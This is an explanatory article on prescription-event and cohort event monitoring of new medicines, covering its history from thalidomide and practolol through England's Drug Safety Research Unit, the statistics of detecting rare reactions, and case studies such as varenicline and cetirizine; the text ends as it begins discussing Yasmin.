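# Cohort event monitoring and prescription-event monitoring: following the first users of new medicines, and of new AI systems

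## What it means to follow the first users of a new medicine

Prescription-event monitoring (PEM) and cohort event monitoring (CEM) are closely related methods of checking a medicine's safety after it has gone on sale. Investigators list people who have started the medicine and, after a set period, find out what has happened to each person's health, whether or not anyone suspects the medicine of causing it. PEM began in England in the early 1980s and finds patients through their prescriptions. In CEM, which comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), health workers enrol patients at the point of treatment. This suits places where people get medicines without a prescription. WHO's *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antimalarial medicines* (2007) describes this as usual for malaria treatment in affected countries.

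Both methods belong to pharmacovigilance, which means detecting and understanding the harms of medicines in use, and both follow ideas that the statistician David Finney set out in 1965. More recently, researchers have begun to enrol people who use AI chatbots and question them over time. How well the medical programmes have worked therefore matters for chatbots too, although people use them without prescriptions or prescribers.

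### Why harms stay unknown until a medicine is on sale

Regulators approve a medicine largely on the results of clinical trials, which include far fewer people than will later take it. Medsafe, the New Zealand medicines regulator, notes that some reactions may not appear until a very large number of people have used a product. *Ascertainment of risk of serious adverse reactions associated with chemoprophylactic antimalarial drugs* discusses three older malaria drugs that doctors came to suspect of causing serious reactions, and puts the frequency of such reactions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000, too rare for trials before approval to identify. If 3,000 people take a drug in its trials, the chance that at least one of them has a 1-in-20,000 reaction is about 14%, and a single case would probably look like coincidence.

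Trials are also short. A six-month trial cannot show a harm that takes two years to develop. Doctors had prescribed the heart medicine practolol for several years before they recognised the eye damage it caused.

Interactions with other medicines are even harder to catch. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes the usual mechanism, in which one drug blocks an enzyme pathway that the body uses to clear another, and the second drug builds up to toxic levels. Suppose 1 in 50 users of a new medicine also takes another particular drug, and the combination harms 1 in 200 of them. The reaction then affects 1 in 10,000 of all users, even though it is common among the people at risk. Trials may contain very few of those people. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* (Torre, Cary and colleagues, 2019), the main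 systematic review of this field, names pregnant women, children and the elderly among the groups that trials frequently exclude.

After launch, the usual safeguard is spontaneous reporting, in which a national centre waits for doctors, patients or companies to send in suspected reactions. It is cheap and covers everyone, and Medsafe considers it a quick way to notice possible problems. It cannot give a rate, though, because the centre knows neither how many reactions occurred nor how many people took the medicine. WHO estimates that fewer than 5% of reactions are reported in developed countries. Forty reports of liver damage might come from ten thousand users or from a million. According to the US regulator, the FDA, the share of cases reported also varies with time since launch, media attention and regulatory activity, so reports can rise after a newspaper story even if harm has not.

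### The basic terms, applied to one medicine

In an English study included in Torre and colleagues' review, investigators followed 12,159 people for three months after they started varenicline, a medicine that helps people stop smoking.

An **event** is any new health problem or other notable change after a person starts the product, such as a broken wrist, a bout of anxiety or an unexpected improvement in asthma. An **adverse reaction** is a harmful event that someone has judged the product to have caused, or possibly caused. WHO asks clinicians to record events without judging causation, because a clinician who reports only suspected reactions will miss the ones that nobody yet expects.

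Torre and colleagues found that published studies often used "adverse event" and "adverse reaction" interchangeably and without defining them. The ICH, the international body that harmonises drug rules, has since adopted a revised guideline that standardises these terms, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The **denominator** is the number of users, or the total time investigators followed them. For varenicline it is 12,159 people, or at most about 36,500 patient-months. The incidence density is the number of new events divided by the time at risk, and it is the fairer measure when some people stop early.

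The study group was an **inception cohort**, meaning that investigators followed every member from first use. A study can instead include **prevalent users**, who are already taking the medicine when follow-up begins. In a Dutch study of 1,418 varenicline users, most of the common reactions had median onset times of three to seven days. A person who joined in the second month would already have passed the period when these reactions usually begin, and anyone who had stopped the drug because of an early reaction would be missing from the study. WHO tells its programmes to exclude patients whom they did not see at the start of treatment.

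A **signal** is evidence of a possible new harm that is strong enough to justify further investigation. In the English study, a comparison of incidence rates raised no signal, and the investigators flagged only anxiety as a potential one. They could not say whether the drug caused it, because giving up smoking also makes people anxious. To settle that, they would have needed a **comparator**, an unexposed group or period that shows what would have happened anyway. Smokers who quit without varenicline would have been the obvious choice.

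### Between spontaneous reporting and comparative research

Spontaneous reporting covers all medicines for as long as they are on the market, but the centre depends on people sending in reports and does not know how many users there are. In event monitoring, investigators follow one medicine for a limited time, count its users and ask about each of them. The design resembles a clinical trial, with two large differences: doctors and patients decide who gets the medicine instead of leaving it to chance, and there is usually no comparison group. Analysts of existing health records or insurance claims can also count users, sometimes in the millions, and can draw comparison groups from the same database. But they rely on data recorded for another purpose, and the FDA cautions that billing databases may lack the detailed and accurate information that some research needs. The ICH recommended M14,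 an international guideline for this kind of analysis, for adoption in 2025 (Eckford, 2025, *ICH to implement M14 Guideline for post-marketing safety submissions*).

Without a comparison group, investigators can measure how often an event occurs but, according to the FDA's guidance, cannot prove that the medicine is associated with it. The FDA also criticises the "unfocused" data collection of event monitoring, which can obscure important signals. If investigators test 200 kinds of event at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will stand out by chance alone.

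For a comparison, WHO prefers to record each patient's events for a week before treatment and a week after. This works well when nothing else changes at the moment of treatment, but it would not have worked for varenicline, because people start the tablets and give up cigarettes at about the same time. WHO also accepts a second cohort on another medicine, with caution, since the two groups may differ in other respects. It rejects matched controls, because selecting them would make an observation of ordinary care artificial.

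Japan's version of prescription-event monitoring, which began in 1997, included a concurrent control group. Torre and colleagues found at least two pilot studies, but nothing from the scheme in the decade they searched. They describe it as complex to manage and say it posed data protection difficulties.

Even with a good comparator, the results can mislead because doctors choose treatments based on patients' conditions, which also affect the outcomes. Hammad and colleagues give the example of antidepressants. Severe depression makes both a prescription and suicidal thoughts more likely, so the drug can appear to cause the thoughts. Conversely, varenicline will look safer than it is if doctors who have read warnings about it steer anxious smokers towards nicotine patches.

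### How many users it takes to find a rare reaction

Suppose a reaction affects each user independently with probability *p*, and never occurs without the drug. The chance that none of *n* users has it is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one case is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*.

If investigators follow *n* people and see no cases, the highest risk *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, *p* = 1−0.05^(1/*n*). For small risks, the natural logarithm of 1−*p* is about −*p*, and that of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for any series of more than 30 patients. With 10,000 users and no cases, the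 true risk is unlikely to exceed about 1 in 3,300.

Investigators use the same arithmetic to plan studies. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, the protocol for a current Chinese study, starts from an earlier estimate that 0.079% of patients react to the injection and calculates that about 3,800 participants give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction. The investigators plan to enrol 20,000, partly to estimate the rate more precisely.

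WHO advises that a meaningful assessment of a possible reaction usually needs at least three cases, although a single serious event can matter clinically. The number of cases of a rare reaction follows a Poisson distribution, so investigators need a cohort large enough to produce about 6.3 cases on average to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three. That means 6,300 users for a 1-in-1,000 reaction and 63,000 for a 1-in-10,000 reaction. The table applies this to 10,000 users, the cohort size that PEM and CEM have traditionally aimed for.

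| True risk | Expected cases in 10,000 users | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 88% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 86% | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 8% |

A cohort of 10,000 is therefore good at finding reactions that affect one user in every 1,000 to 2,000, but often misses much rarer ones. These figures hold only if investigators learn every user's outcome. If half the questionnaires never come back, the effective cohort is 5,000.

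Torre and colleagues report that some researchers conclude spontaneous reporting is the better tool for rare reactions, followed by a comparative study to confirm the signal. A simple calculation supports this conclusion. If a million people take a medicine and 1 in 10,000 has a particular reaction, there will be 100 cases. Even if doctors report only 5% of them, the national centre will receive five reports, whereas a monitored cohort of 10,000 would contain one case on average. The cohort does, however, give a reliable rate for less rare reactions, and a chance of noticing reactions that doctors do not report because they do not suspect the medicine.

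### Why the arithmetic fails for common events

The rule of three only works if the event hardly ever happens without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study that could not rely on this. The investigators wanted to know whether methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, harmed the liver. If they had seen no liver events in 1,250 patients, they could have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 events among these patients even without the drug, so a count of zero was unlikely, and a count of 16 would not by itself have shown whether the drug was harmful. They added a concurrent control cohort of similar size and a comparison group of 10,000 patients from another period.

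Anxiety after varenicline is a harder case. If, for illustration, 5% of people who give up smoking would report anxiety within three months without any drug, that makes about 608 among 12,159 people. If varenicline caused anxiety in one more user per thousand, the total would rise by about 12. Chance alone moves the count by about 24 in either direction, so the extra cases would not stand out. Chance would matter less in a larger cohort, but the investigators would still need to know the background rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody knows it that precisely. A study with a proper comparison group would need roughly 750,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 5.0% from 5.1%.

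Event monitoring works best for harms that are moderately rare and unusual in themselves. When a harm resembles something common in everyday life, or the condition that led the person to the product, counting more users does not help much without a comparator.

### What the published studies look like

Torre and colleagues use the name "intensive monitoring" for this whole family of methods. They define it as an observational inception cohort of people exposed to a given medicine, for whom investigators collect new data over a set period from the first day of use. The definition excludes randomised trials, studies in automated databases, registries and spontaneous reports. They selected 69 studies from 1,400 citations. These studies took place in 26 countries and were published between 2006 and 2016, and five established programmes produced 48 of them.

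| Programme | Who reports events | Studies | Median cohort | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEM, England | General practitioners | 18 | 10,480 | 6 months |
| Modified PEM, England (longer, study-specific questionnaire) | General practitioners | 8 | 7,420 | about 6 months |
| CEM, mostly in Africa | Health workers and patients | 12 | 4,789 | 3 weeks |
| Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme, New Zealand | Prescribing doctors | 4 | 6,891 | 15 months |
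| Lareb Intensive Monitoring, Netherlands | Patients | 6 | 1,463 | 5 months |

Of the other 21 studies, 14 dealt with vaccines.

Investigators reported similar weaknesses across programmes. Some doctors or patients did not reply, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Most studies had no control group. Some malaria studies did not separate events before treatment from events after it, so they counted existing symptoms as effects of the drug. Patients who reported for themselves may have been more willing to reply if something had gone wrong, and they were a poor source on serious and fatal outcomes because those who had died or were too ill could not reply.

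Torre and colleagues gave the studies an average quality score of 9.7 out of 13. They had shortened their checklist from 27 items, partly because most of the studies had only one group, so a good score is little evidence that a study could distinguish a drug's effects from background illness.

Their own main concern was coverage, because only a fifth of the studies took place in hospitals, where many new medicines for cancer and autoimmune disease are now first used. The studies were also slow. WHO describes the basic function of event monitoring as early warning, but the median PEM study took almost three years to complete, although patients were typically followed for six months.

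## Practolol and the British proposals for monitored release

The idea of following every user of a new medicine came out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a mild sedative, damaged about 500 children in Britain before they were born. Teeling Smith (1982) recalls in *Adverse Reactions and the Community* that nobody anywhere was then monitoring new medicines systematically. The first warning came from a doctor who noticed the same deformities in babies born to his patients.

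David Finney, the statistician whose ideas underlie both PEM and CEM, began a sabbatical year at Harvard in 1962. A colleague in preventive medicine suggested he consider how statisticians might help to predict or prevent another such tragedy. There were no data to analyse, so Finney began to think about how to collect some. He sent a report to the British and American health ministries and to WHO, and developed it in several papers. The best known, *The design and logic of a monitor of drug use* (1965), contains the principles of prescription-event monitoring.

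### Recording an event without judging its cause

Baecker (1974), in *A Study of Automated Information Processing Systems in Drug Reaction Surveillance*, quotes the core of the plan from a 1964 paper by Finney. A panel of doctors or hospitals would report every use of certain drugs, with each patient's age, sex, occupation and medical history. They would also report every event on a long, carefully prepared list, whether or not they thought the drug was involved. A central computer would compile the reports continuously so that analysts could look for hints of unexpected effects.

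The plan separates a doctor's observation, such as a patient's dry eyes, from the doctor's opinion that a tablet caused it. A report of a suspected reaction combines the two. The opinion depends on what doctors already know about the tablet, and they know little about a new medicine.

An individual doctor also sees too few users to notice a pattern. Suppose 2,000 doctors each have five patients on a new drug, and the drug doubles the frequency of dry eyes from 1% to 2%. Only about eight of the doctors will see two or more cases, and even they could reasonably attribute them to chance. A centre that receives all the records will count about 200 cases instead of the expected 100. It can recognise the excess only if it knows how many cases to expect, which is why Finney's panel would have been more useful if it covered several drugs for the same illness.

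Doctors often failed to report even when they had good reason to suspect a drug. Crooks (1977), in *The Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, describes 53 women who died from blood clots in 1966 while taking the contraceptive pill. Their general practitioners knew they were taking it but reported only two of the deaths through the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system of spontaneous reporting.

The Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program adopted much of Finney's approach in 1966. It placed a trained nurse on each participating hospital ward to record every drug given. When a patient left, the nurse asked the doctor about some 20 kinds of event, such as fever, bleeding and sudden death, and whether anyone had attributed them to a drug. By 1977 the programme held data on 35,000 admissions, but Crooks considered such hospital schemes too small. They were also poorly suited to finding harms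 that developed slowly in people taking tablets at home.

### How doctors recognised the harm from practolol

Practolol caused that kind of harm. The British company ICI launched it in 1970 under the name Eraldin. It was a beta-blocker, a type of drug that reduces the effect of adrenaline on the heart.

In 1973 doctors published two reports of an illness resembling lupus in a few patients taking practolol. Felix, Ive and Dahl (1974), in *Cutaneous and Ocular Reactions to Practolol*, then described 21 patients with rashes whom they had seen over two years. Three of them had lasting eye damage. The following March, the eye surgeon Peter Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, reported on 27 patients with dry, scarred eyes. Some also had ulcers in the nose, damage to the inner ear, or inflammation of the membranes around the lungs or bowel. Three suffered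 profound loss of sight. The patients' symptoms improved when they stopped the drug, but most still produced too few tears.

Each of these complaints had more familiar explanations. The rash looked like eczema in some patients and like lupus or psoriasis in others. Many people who have never taken a beta-blocker have dry eyes or fluid in the middle ear. A patient with several of the complaints might see a different specialist for each, none of whom would have had an obvious reason to ask about a heart tablet. The Independent's obituary of Wright, *Peter Wright* (2003), links the discovery to his joint research with specialists in skin disease and immunology. According to Teeling Smith, the discovery was also delayed because few people took practolol at first and the reactions developed slowly.

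By the end of 1974 the company had received 164 reports and written to all doctors. The Committee on Safety of Medicines, the expert body that ran the Yellow Card scheme, issued a formal warning early in 1975. The company restricted the drug to hospitals that July and withdrew the tablets in September 1976. Teeling Smith puts total use by then at about one million patient-years, with somewhat more than 1,000 cases of damage. That is roughly one known case per 1,000 patient-years, and the true rate was probably higher, since doctors do not report every case. He also points out that practolol saved lives, which made withdrawing it a harder decision than withdrawing thalidomide.

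In *Testing times*, the sociologists Abraham and Davis (2006) call practolol the first British drug disaster since the reforms that followed thalidomide. They argue that those reforms had not produced the strict control the public expected.

### Would better records in trials have revealed it?

In *The case for recording events in clinical trials*, Skegg and Doll (1977) proposed that doctors in trials record all adverse events, including those they did not regard as reactions, and report them to the centre coordinating the trial. The centre would then compare treated patients with controls. They wrote that this method "might have revealed" the eye damage caused by practolol before the drug went on sale in 1970.

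A large trial under way when the harm came to light gives some idea of how likely a trial was to detect it. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) reports on 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks. The trial was stopped early because of serious reactions "reported elsewhere", so the warning evidently came from other doctors' patients rather than from the trial's own comparison. If half of the trial's patients had taken practolol for a full year, the known rate of damage would have produced only one or two cases.

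At the same rate, a trial before launch that gave 500 patients practolol for a year would have produced half a case on average. Skegg and Doll's claim is therefore plausible only if milder eye trouble was much more common than the damage that doctors eventually reported, which it may have been. If doctors reported only one case in 20, about ten of the 500 patients would have had affected eyes, and a comparison with controls might just have shown the difference. The method would still have failed if most of the damage took longer than a year to appear.

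Skegg later helped to test event recording in a small trial, reported in *Event recording in a clinical trial of a new medicine* (Simpson, Tiplady and Skegg, 1980). Twenty-four obese patients took the drug zimelidine and a placebo for eight weeks each, in random order. Every week the researchers asked about any symptoms or ailments and recorded all of them. Each patient was their own control, which removes many of the differences between people that confuse other comparisons. However, an effect seen in none of the 24 patients could still affect up to 12% of users, by the same calculation as the rule of three.

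Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, reviewed how 18 important reactions were discovered and found that the first alert had almost always been an anecdotal report. He too recommended recording events in trials to get earlier alerts. But event recording could not make up for trials that were too small or too short, and in the late 1970s British doctors were also arguing about how to record events after a drug's launch.

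### Whom to enrol and who should report

The British proposals used the terms "restricted", "registered", "monitored" and "recorded" release loosely. Crooks used "monitored" and "recorded" release interchangeably for a system in which health professionals would have to follow up patients on designated new drugs and report what happened to them. Teeling Smith later used "monitored release" for schemes that often looked for specific effects that were already suspected.

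| Proposal | Patients | Who would report | What they would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollery, 1977 | A large first quota, listed on a register | Patients, by post | Symptoms |
| Inman, 1977 | All patients up to a fixed number, for a set period | Doctors, on a standard form | All adverse events |
| Lawson and Henry, 1977 | A study cohort and controls, reviewed yearly for five years | General practitioners, from their records | Deaths, hospital admissions and outpatient visits |
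| Committee on Safety of Medicines, 1979 | A sample of monitored patients | Doctors | All significant clinical events |

Colin Dollery, a clinical pharmacologist, set out his plan in the discussion printed with Crooks's paper. He would have kept a new drug off general sale until the quota was full. This would have given investigators a complete list of early users and companies a strong reason to cooperate, but other patients would have had to wait. Dollery also regretted that monitored release had become linked to promotion. A company that asks doctors to monitor its new drug is also encouraging them to prescribe it.

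In the same discussion William Inman, who had worked on the Yellow Card scheme with Finney, wanted to leave doctors free to prescribe the drug and patients free to take it. He warned that even this would need far more staff than Britain's four people at headquarters and 60 in the field.

D. R. Laurence, another speaker, said that the Medicines Commission, a government advisory body, was working on a scheme for the first 2,500 users of a new drug. A group of that size has a 92% chance of including at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction, but less than an even chance of including at least three. A later proposal raised the number to 10,000 in order to detect any event that affected more than 1 patient in 1,000.

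Lawson and Henry (1977), in *Monitoring adverse reactions to new drugs*, gave most thought to who should be in charge. They considered the Committee on Safety of Medicines, a medical royal college and a drug company, and thought none of them ideal. They saw attractions in an independent university body with a central grant. Their scheme would have suited practolol better than the other proposals in one respect, because its five annual reviews would have given slow damage time to appear. But general practitioners would have looked for deaths, hospital admissions and outpatient visits, so the scheme would have missed a patient who mentioned sore eyes only to their general practitioner. Dollery's questionnaire could have picked up that complaint if it had gone out late enough.

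### A monitored release that found nothing new

*Methodology of monitored release of a new preparation* (Harcus, Ward and Smith, 1979) describes the one-year monitored release in Britain of buprenorphine, a painkiller sold as Temgesic. The investigators collected data from 1,736 doctors on 9,123 patients, who received the drug 17,120 times in total. The results agreed with those from the 483 hospital patients studied before licensing, and there were no important new adverse effects. Harcus and colleagues concluded that the exercise was reassuring, but they questioned whether monitored release was useful beyond that.

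The reassurance was stronger than this suggests. A reaction seen in none of 483 patients could still affect up to about 1 user in 160, but the limit falls to about 1 in 3,000 if none of 9,123 patients has it. A reaction that affects 1 user in 1,000 had only a 38% chance of appearing before licensing, but was almost certain to appear during the monitored release. For a 1-in-5,000 reaction, the chance rose from 9% to 84%, although the chance of seeing at least three cases, enough to look like a pattern, was only 28%.

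The average patient received the drug fewer than two times, so the study could reveal little about harm from months of use. Even a cohort several times as large would probably have missed a reaction like practolol's if each patient had taken only two doses. The calculation also depends on complete reporting. If some doctors stopped using the drug after a bad result and never returned a form, the true risk could be higher than the calculated limit.

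One uneventful study cannot show that a method of detection does not work. Teeling Smith counted three serious episodes between 1962 and 1982 that monitoring could have caught sooner. If companies launched 20 new drugs a year, that is three in 400, so a perfect monitoring scheme would have found no disaster in more than 99% of the drugs it covered. Smaller discoveries would have been more frequent, but Harcus and colleagues' uneventful result was the most likely one whether or not monitored release worked.

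### The argument over cost, and Inman's unit

Cost was the objection that prevailed. Teeling Smith cites an estimate that monitoring 20 new drugs in 100,000 patients each for three years would cost £240 million a year, at 1977 prices. Taking benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug withdrawn in 1982, as an example, he calculated a cost of £55 million per life saved, at 1982 prices. He called the figures highly theoretical. They depend heavily on the choice of 100,000 patients, the number needed to detect reactions as rare as 1 in 10,000. If costs rise in proportion to numbers, a scheme with 10,000 patients per drug would have cost about a tenth as much. His calculation also leaves out non-fatal harm, such as the loss of sight that practolol caused.

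The government was unwilling to pay for its own national scheme. According to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, the health minister Gerard Vaughan saw no need for another body to oversee drug monitoring. He also opposed involving patients more directly, because they find it difficult to tell an adverse reaction from an ordinary illness. This is a reasonable objection to asking patients for suspected reactions, but a much weaker one to event recording, where they would not have to tell the two apart. Doctors had also struggled to make this distinction with practolol.

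In November 1980 Vaughan turned down two pilot schemes that the Committee on Safety of Medicines had proposed. One was a retrospective assessment of drug safety, and the other would have linked existing medical records. According to Hansard, he said that the pilots would be very costly, that permanent national versions would be prohibitively so, and that there were serious doubts about whether the retrospective assessment was feasible.

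Earlier in 1980 Inman had gone outside the regulator and founded the Drug Surveillance Research Unit, later the Drug Safety Research Unit, at Southampton University. It was close to the independent university body that Lawson and Henry had favoured. Vaughan told Parliament in the same answer that his department helped to fund the new unit. Inman did not need Dollery's quota, because he could identify a drug's users from National Health Service prescriptions while the drug was on general sale.

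## Prescription-event monitoring in England

The Drug Safety Research Unit in Southampton sent out its first questionnaires in January 1982, about two arthritis drugs, fenbufen and benoxaprofen. It could find the drugs' users without asking doctors to register anyone, because National Health Service (NHS) prescriptions written by general practitioners (GPs) in England ended up in a single national office that paid the pharmacists. Kiyoshi Kubota's thesis, *Within-drug comparison for Prescription-Event Monitoring (PEM)* (1996), written after more than four years at the unit, describes the early arrangements.

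### From the prescription to the green form

Suppose a GP in Leeds prescribes a new blood-pressure tablet to a 60-year-old woman. She takes the prescription to a pharmacist, who dispenses the tablets and sends the form to the Prescription Pricing Authority, which works out what the NHS owes. The authority picks out the prescriptions for the new drug and passes their details, including the woman's name and address, to the unit.

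At first the authority's clerks did this by eye. They could reliably remember only four drug names, so the unit could follow only four drugs at a time. Computers removed that limit during the 1980s, although the unit still worked from photocopied prescriptions until magnetic tapes replaced them in 1993. The authority's routine computer files left out patients' names and addresses for privacy, so clerks recorded them for the unit and erased them after the tape was sent.

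The unit posts a questionnaire, the "green form", to each patient's GP six to twelve months after the first prescription. The unit starts with the earliest prescriptions and continues until it has enough patients, usually 10,000. GPs receive no payment for a standard green form, and the unit sends each GP no more than four a month to limit their work.

The GP learns that the woman is in a study only when the form arrives, so the study cannot have influenced the decision to prescribe. This answers Dollery's worry that monitored release had become a way to promote new drugs. According to Kubota, the unit campaigned strongly against companies that used supposed safety studies to increase sales.

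The GP completes the form from the woman's medical notes. NHS notes normally cover a patient's whole life, move with the patient to a new practice and include information from hospitals. The GP can therefore report a headache as well as a stroke treated in hospital, but not a symptom she never mentioned to a doctor.

Nobody asks the woman for her consent. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows medical researchers to use identifiable patient information without consent if they obtain official approval, which the unit received from a national ethics and confidentiality committee in October 2009. If the unit had to obtain consent first, it would lose the patients who did not answer, and it could not ask those who had died.

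When the form comes back, staff code each event using the unit's own dictionary of terms. "Blurred vision" corresponds to two terms in the dictionary and "gastro-intestinal disturbances" to six, including nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea. If 30 patients have the same stomach complaint and their doctors describe it in six different ways, an analyst who looks at one term at a time may see only five cases under each term.

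For selected events, the unit sends the GP a second questionnaire to establish what happened and what, other than the drug, might explain it. The unit also collects the outcomes of pregnancies in which the woman took a new drug.

This method misses patients who receive a drug only in hospital, because the pricing authority receives GPs' prescriptions but has no record of hospital drugs. The unit has also used only prescriptions from England, although similar offices exist in the other parts of the United Kingdom.

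### What doctors report

The green form defines an event broadly. New diagnoses, referrals to a consultant, hospital admissions and suspected drug reactions all count, as do important changes in laboratory results and any other complaint the doctor thought important enough to write in the notes. An unexpected change in an existing illness also counts, even if it is an improvement.

The early forms gave a broken leg as an example of an event. According to the forms, a drug could cause more fractures by lowering blood pressure, affecting the nervous system or weakening bone. Few doctors would otherwise attribute a fracture to a tablet.

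Investigators also asked doctors to return the early forms even if they were blank or there was nothing to report. This let them add patients without events to the denominator, since they could not tell from a missing form whether a patient was well.

The unit changed the form several times:

- Later in 1982 it added separate columns for events during treatment and events after it.
- In 1986 it added a box for the reason for stopping the drug and the name of any replacement.
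- In 1994 it began to ask doctors specifically to say if they suspected that the drug had caused an event.

The last change added the doctor's opinion, which Finney had wanted to keep separate from the observation. But it did not narrow what doctors had to report, because suspected reactions had always been only one part of the definition.

*Post-marketing studies* (1998), a review of the unit's work, reports 65 completed studies with an average of 10,979 patients. By 2011 the unit had completed 109 studies. The median cohort was 11,680 patients, and half of the cohorts had between 8,670 and 13,632. Doctors returned about 50% of the forms.

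These cohorts are large, but the results come late. The unit must wait for enough people to start the drug, which can take a year or two, and then wait another six to twelve months before sending each form. Kubota argued that if trials and spontaneous reporting both work well, they will usually find a reaction that affects more than 1 user in 1,000 before PEM can. He thought PEM had contributed mainly by strengthening or testing suspicions from elsewhere. The case for using PEM to look for new harms rested on exceptions such as practolol, a drug with a fairly common reaction that doctors had missed for years.

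### Comparing the first month with the next five

The unit had to pick out possible reactions from thousands of events without an untreated group. One method was to compare each event's incidence density in the first month after the prescription with its incidence density in months two to six. Many reactions begin soon after a person starts a drug, while unrelated illnesses should be spread more evenly.

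Suppose doctors report dizziness 57 times during 9,500 patient-months in the first month, and 76 times during 38,000 patient-months in the next five. (The second figure is less than five times the first because some patients have stopped the drug.) These are invented numbers. The rates are:

- month 1: 57 / 9,500 = 6.0 per 1,000 patient-months
- months 2–6: 76 / 38,000 = 2.0 per 1,000 patient-months

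The difference is 4.0 per 1,000. To find its margin of error, investigators treat each count as a Poisson variable, whose variance is about equal to the count itself. If *N* is the number of events and *D* the patient-months, the 99% interval is

(*N*₁/*D*₁ − *N*₂/*D*₂) ± 2.58 × √(*N*₁/*D*₁² + *N*₂/*D*₂²).

In this example the square root is 0.83 per 1,000, so the interval runs from about 1.9 to 6.1 and does not include zero. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the excess. At the later rate, investigators would have expected only 19 cases in the first month.

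The 99% level gives some protection against false alarms. Among 200 kinds of event, chance alone should produce about two instead of ten.

The simple formula works poorly when there are few events. If five patients among 10,000 have a reaction in the first month and none do afterwards, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1 per 1,000 and includes zero. Yet if each event were equally likely to fall in any of the six months, the chance of all five falling in the first would be about 1 in 7,800. Kubota used a likelihood-ratio test, which works better in such cases.

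#### Two hay fever tablets

Kubota tested the comparison on drugs that the unit had already studied, to see whether it would pick out their known reactions. It clearly picked out drowsiness, a known reaction to cetirizine, an antihistamine for hay fever. Doctors reported drowsiness 42 times in the first month and 13 times in the next five, a rate 16 times as high in the first month.

The comparison also flagged asthma (3.2 times as frequent in the first month) and conjunctivitis (2.6 times). Both often accompany hay fever, so people probably start cetirizine when their allergies are bad and see their doctor less about them afterwards. The results for loratadine, a similar tablet, were much the same. The comparison flagged six events. Two of them, drowsiness and sedation, were known reactions, and the other four could have come from the patients' allergies.

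For cetirizine, the comparison picked out only drowsiness from the 23 adverse reactions that the standard British prescribing guide listed for antihistamines. It did better with nedocromil, an inhaled asthma drug, picking out five of seven known reactions. The result for cetirizine may be poor partly because the list covered the whole class of drugs. Cetirizine may not cause some of the reactions, and most of them were rare in the cohort.

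Kubota's denominator for cetirizine is 9,550 patient-months in the first month and 47,682 in the next five, almost exactly five times as many. Many people take hay fever tablets for only a few weeks, so the later figure evidently includes a lot of time after patients had stopped taking them. Drowsiness may have become less frequent because people got used to the drug or because they had stopped it, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

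Kubota concluded that the comparison was a useful first screen but not in itself evidence that a drug had caused an event. Investigators still had to examine each excess in some other way.

Prescription-event monitoring can compare cohorts of people taking similar drugs. In the first month, doctors reported drowsiness in 4.4 per 1,000 cetirizine users and 1.3 per 1,000 loratadine users. The ratio was about 3.4, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.5. Both groups mostly had the same illness, and their doctors had filled in the same kind of form. If GPs left out half of the drowsiness cases in both groups, the ratio would stay the same. But it would be misleading if GPs tended to give one drug to people who had already complained of drowsiness on another.

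Comparisons across unrelated drugs are harder to interpret. *Prescription-Event Monitoring* (2007) describes an experiment with the proportional reporting ratio, a measure more often used with spontaneous reports. For each of ten drugs, the researchers divided a particular event's share of all the drug's events by that event's share for 81 other drugs. For three drugs whose users tended to have few events each, the ratios were systematically higher when the researchers counted events instead of patients.

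Suppose 1% of the users of two drugs have headaches. If 10,000 users of the first drug have 2,000 events in total, headaches make up 5% of them. If 10,000 users of the second drug are sicker and have 10,000 events, headaches make up only 1%. The ratio of these percentages is five, although the risk of a headache is the same for both drugs. PEM investigators know how many users there are, so they can avoid this error by comparing rates per user.

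#### What the comparison misses

Comparing event rates between two periods of treatment will miss a harm that a drug causes at a steady rate while patients keep taking it. If the drug raises the rate of falls from 2 to 4 per 1,000 patient-months in every month, the rate will be 4 in both periods, even though the drug has doubled the risk.

Delayed harm can produce the opposite pattern, a higher rate in months two to six. Investigators can look for this too, but only within the period the form covers, which might have been too short to detect the harm from practolol.

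The reasons doctors give for stopping a drug can also help show whether it caused an event. If 40 of the 57 patients with early dizziness stopped the tablets because of it, they or their doctors probably suspected the drug. If hardly any of the patients with early asthma stopped, their illness is a more likely explanation than the drug. Investigators can rank the reasons for stopping and compare them with the events that were more frequent in the first month. Events near the top of both lists deserve further investigation.

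But this clue depends on somebody already suspecting the drug. A patient on practolol who saw an eye specialist about sore eyes would probably have kept taking the drug. Reasons for stopping are therefore more useful for strengthening a suspicion than for finding a harm nobody has thought of.

### Venous clots in women taking Yasmin

Yasmin is a contraceptive pill that contains oestrogen and a newer hormone, drospirenone. By the time it came onto the British market in 2002, doctors elsewhere in Europe had reported 40 cases of venous clots in women taking it, two of them fatal. All pills of this type raise the risk of clots, and spontaneous reports could not show whether Yasmin raised it more than older pills did.

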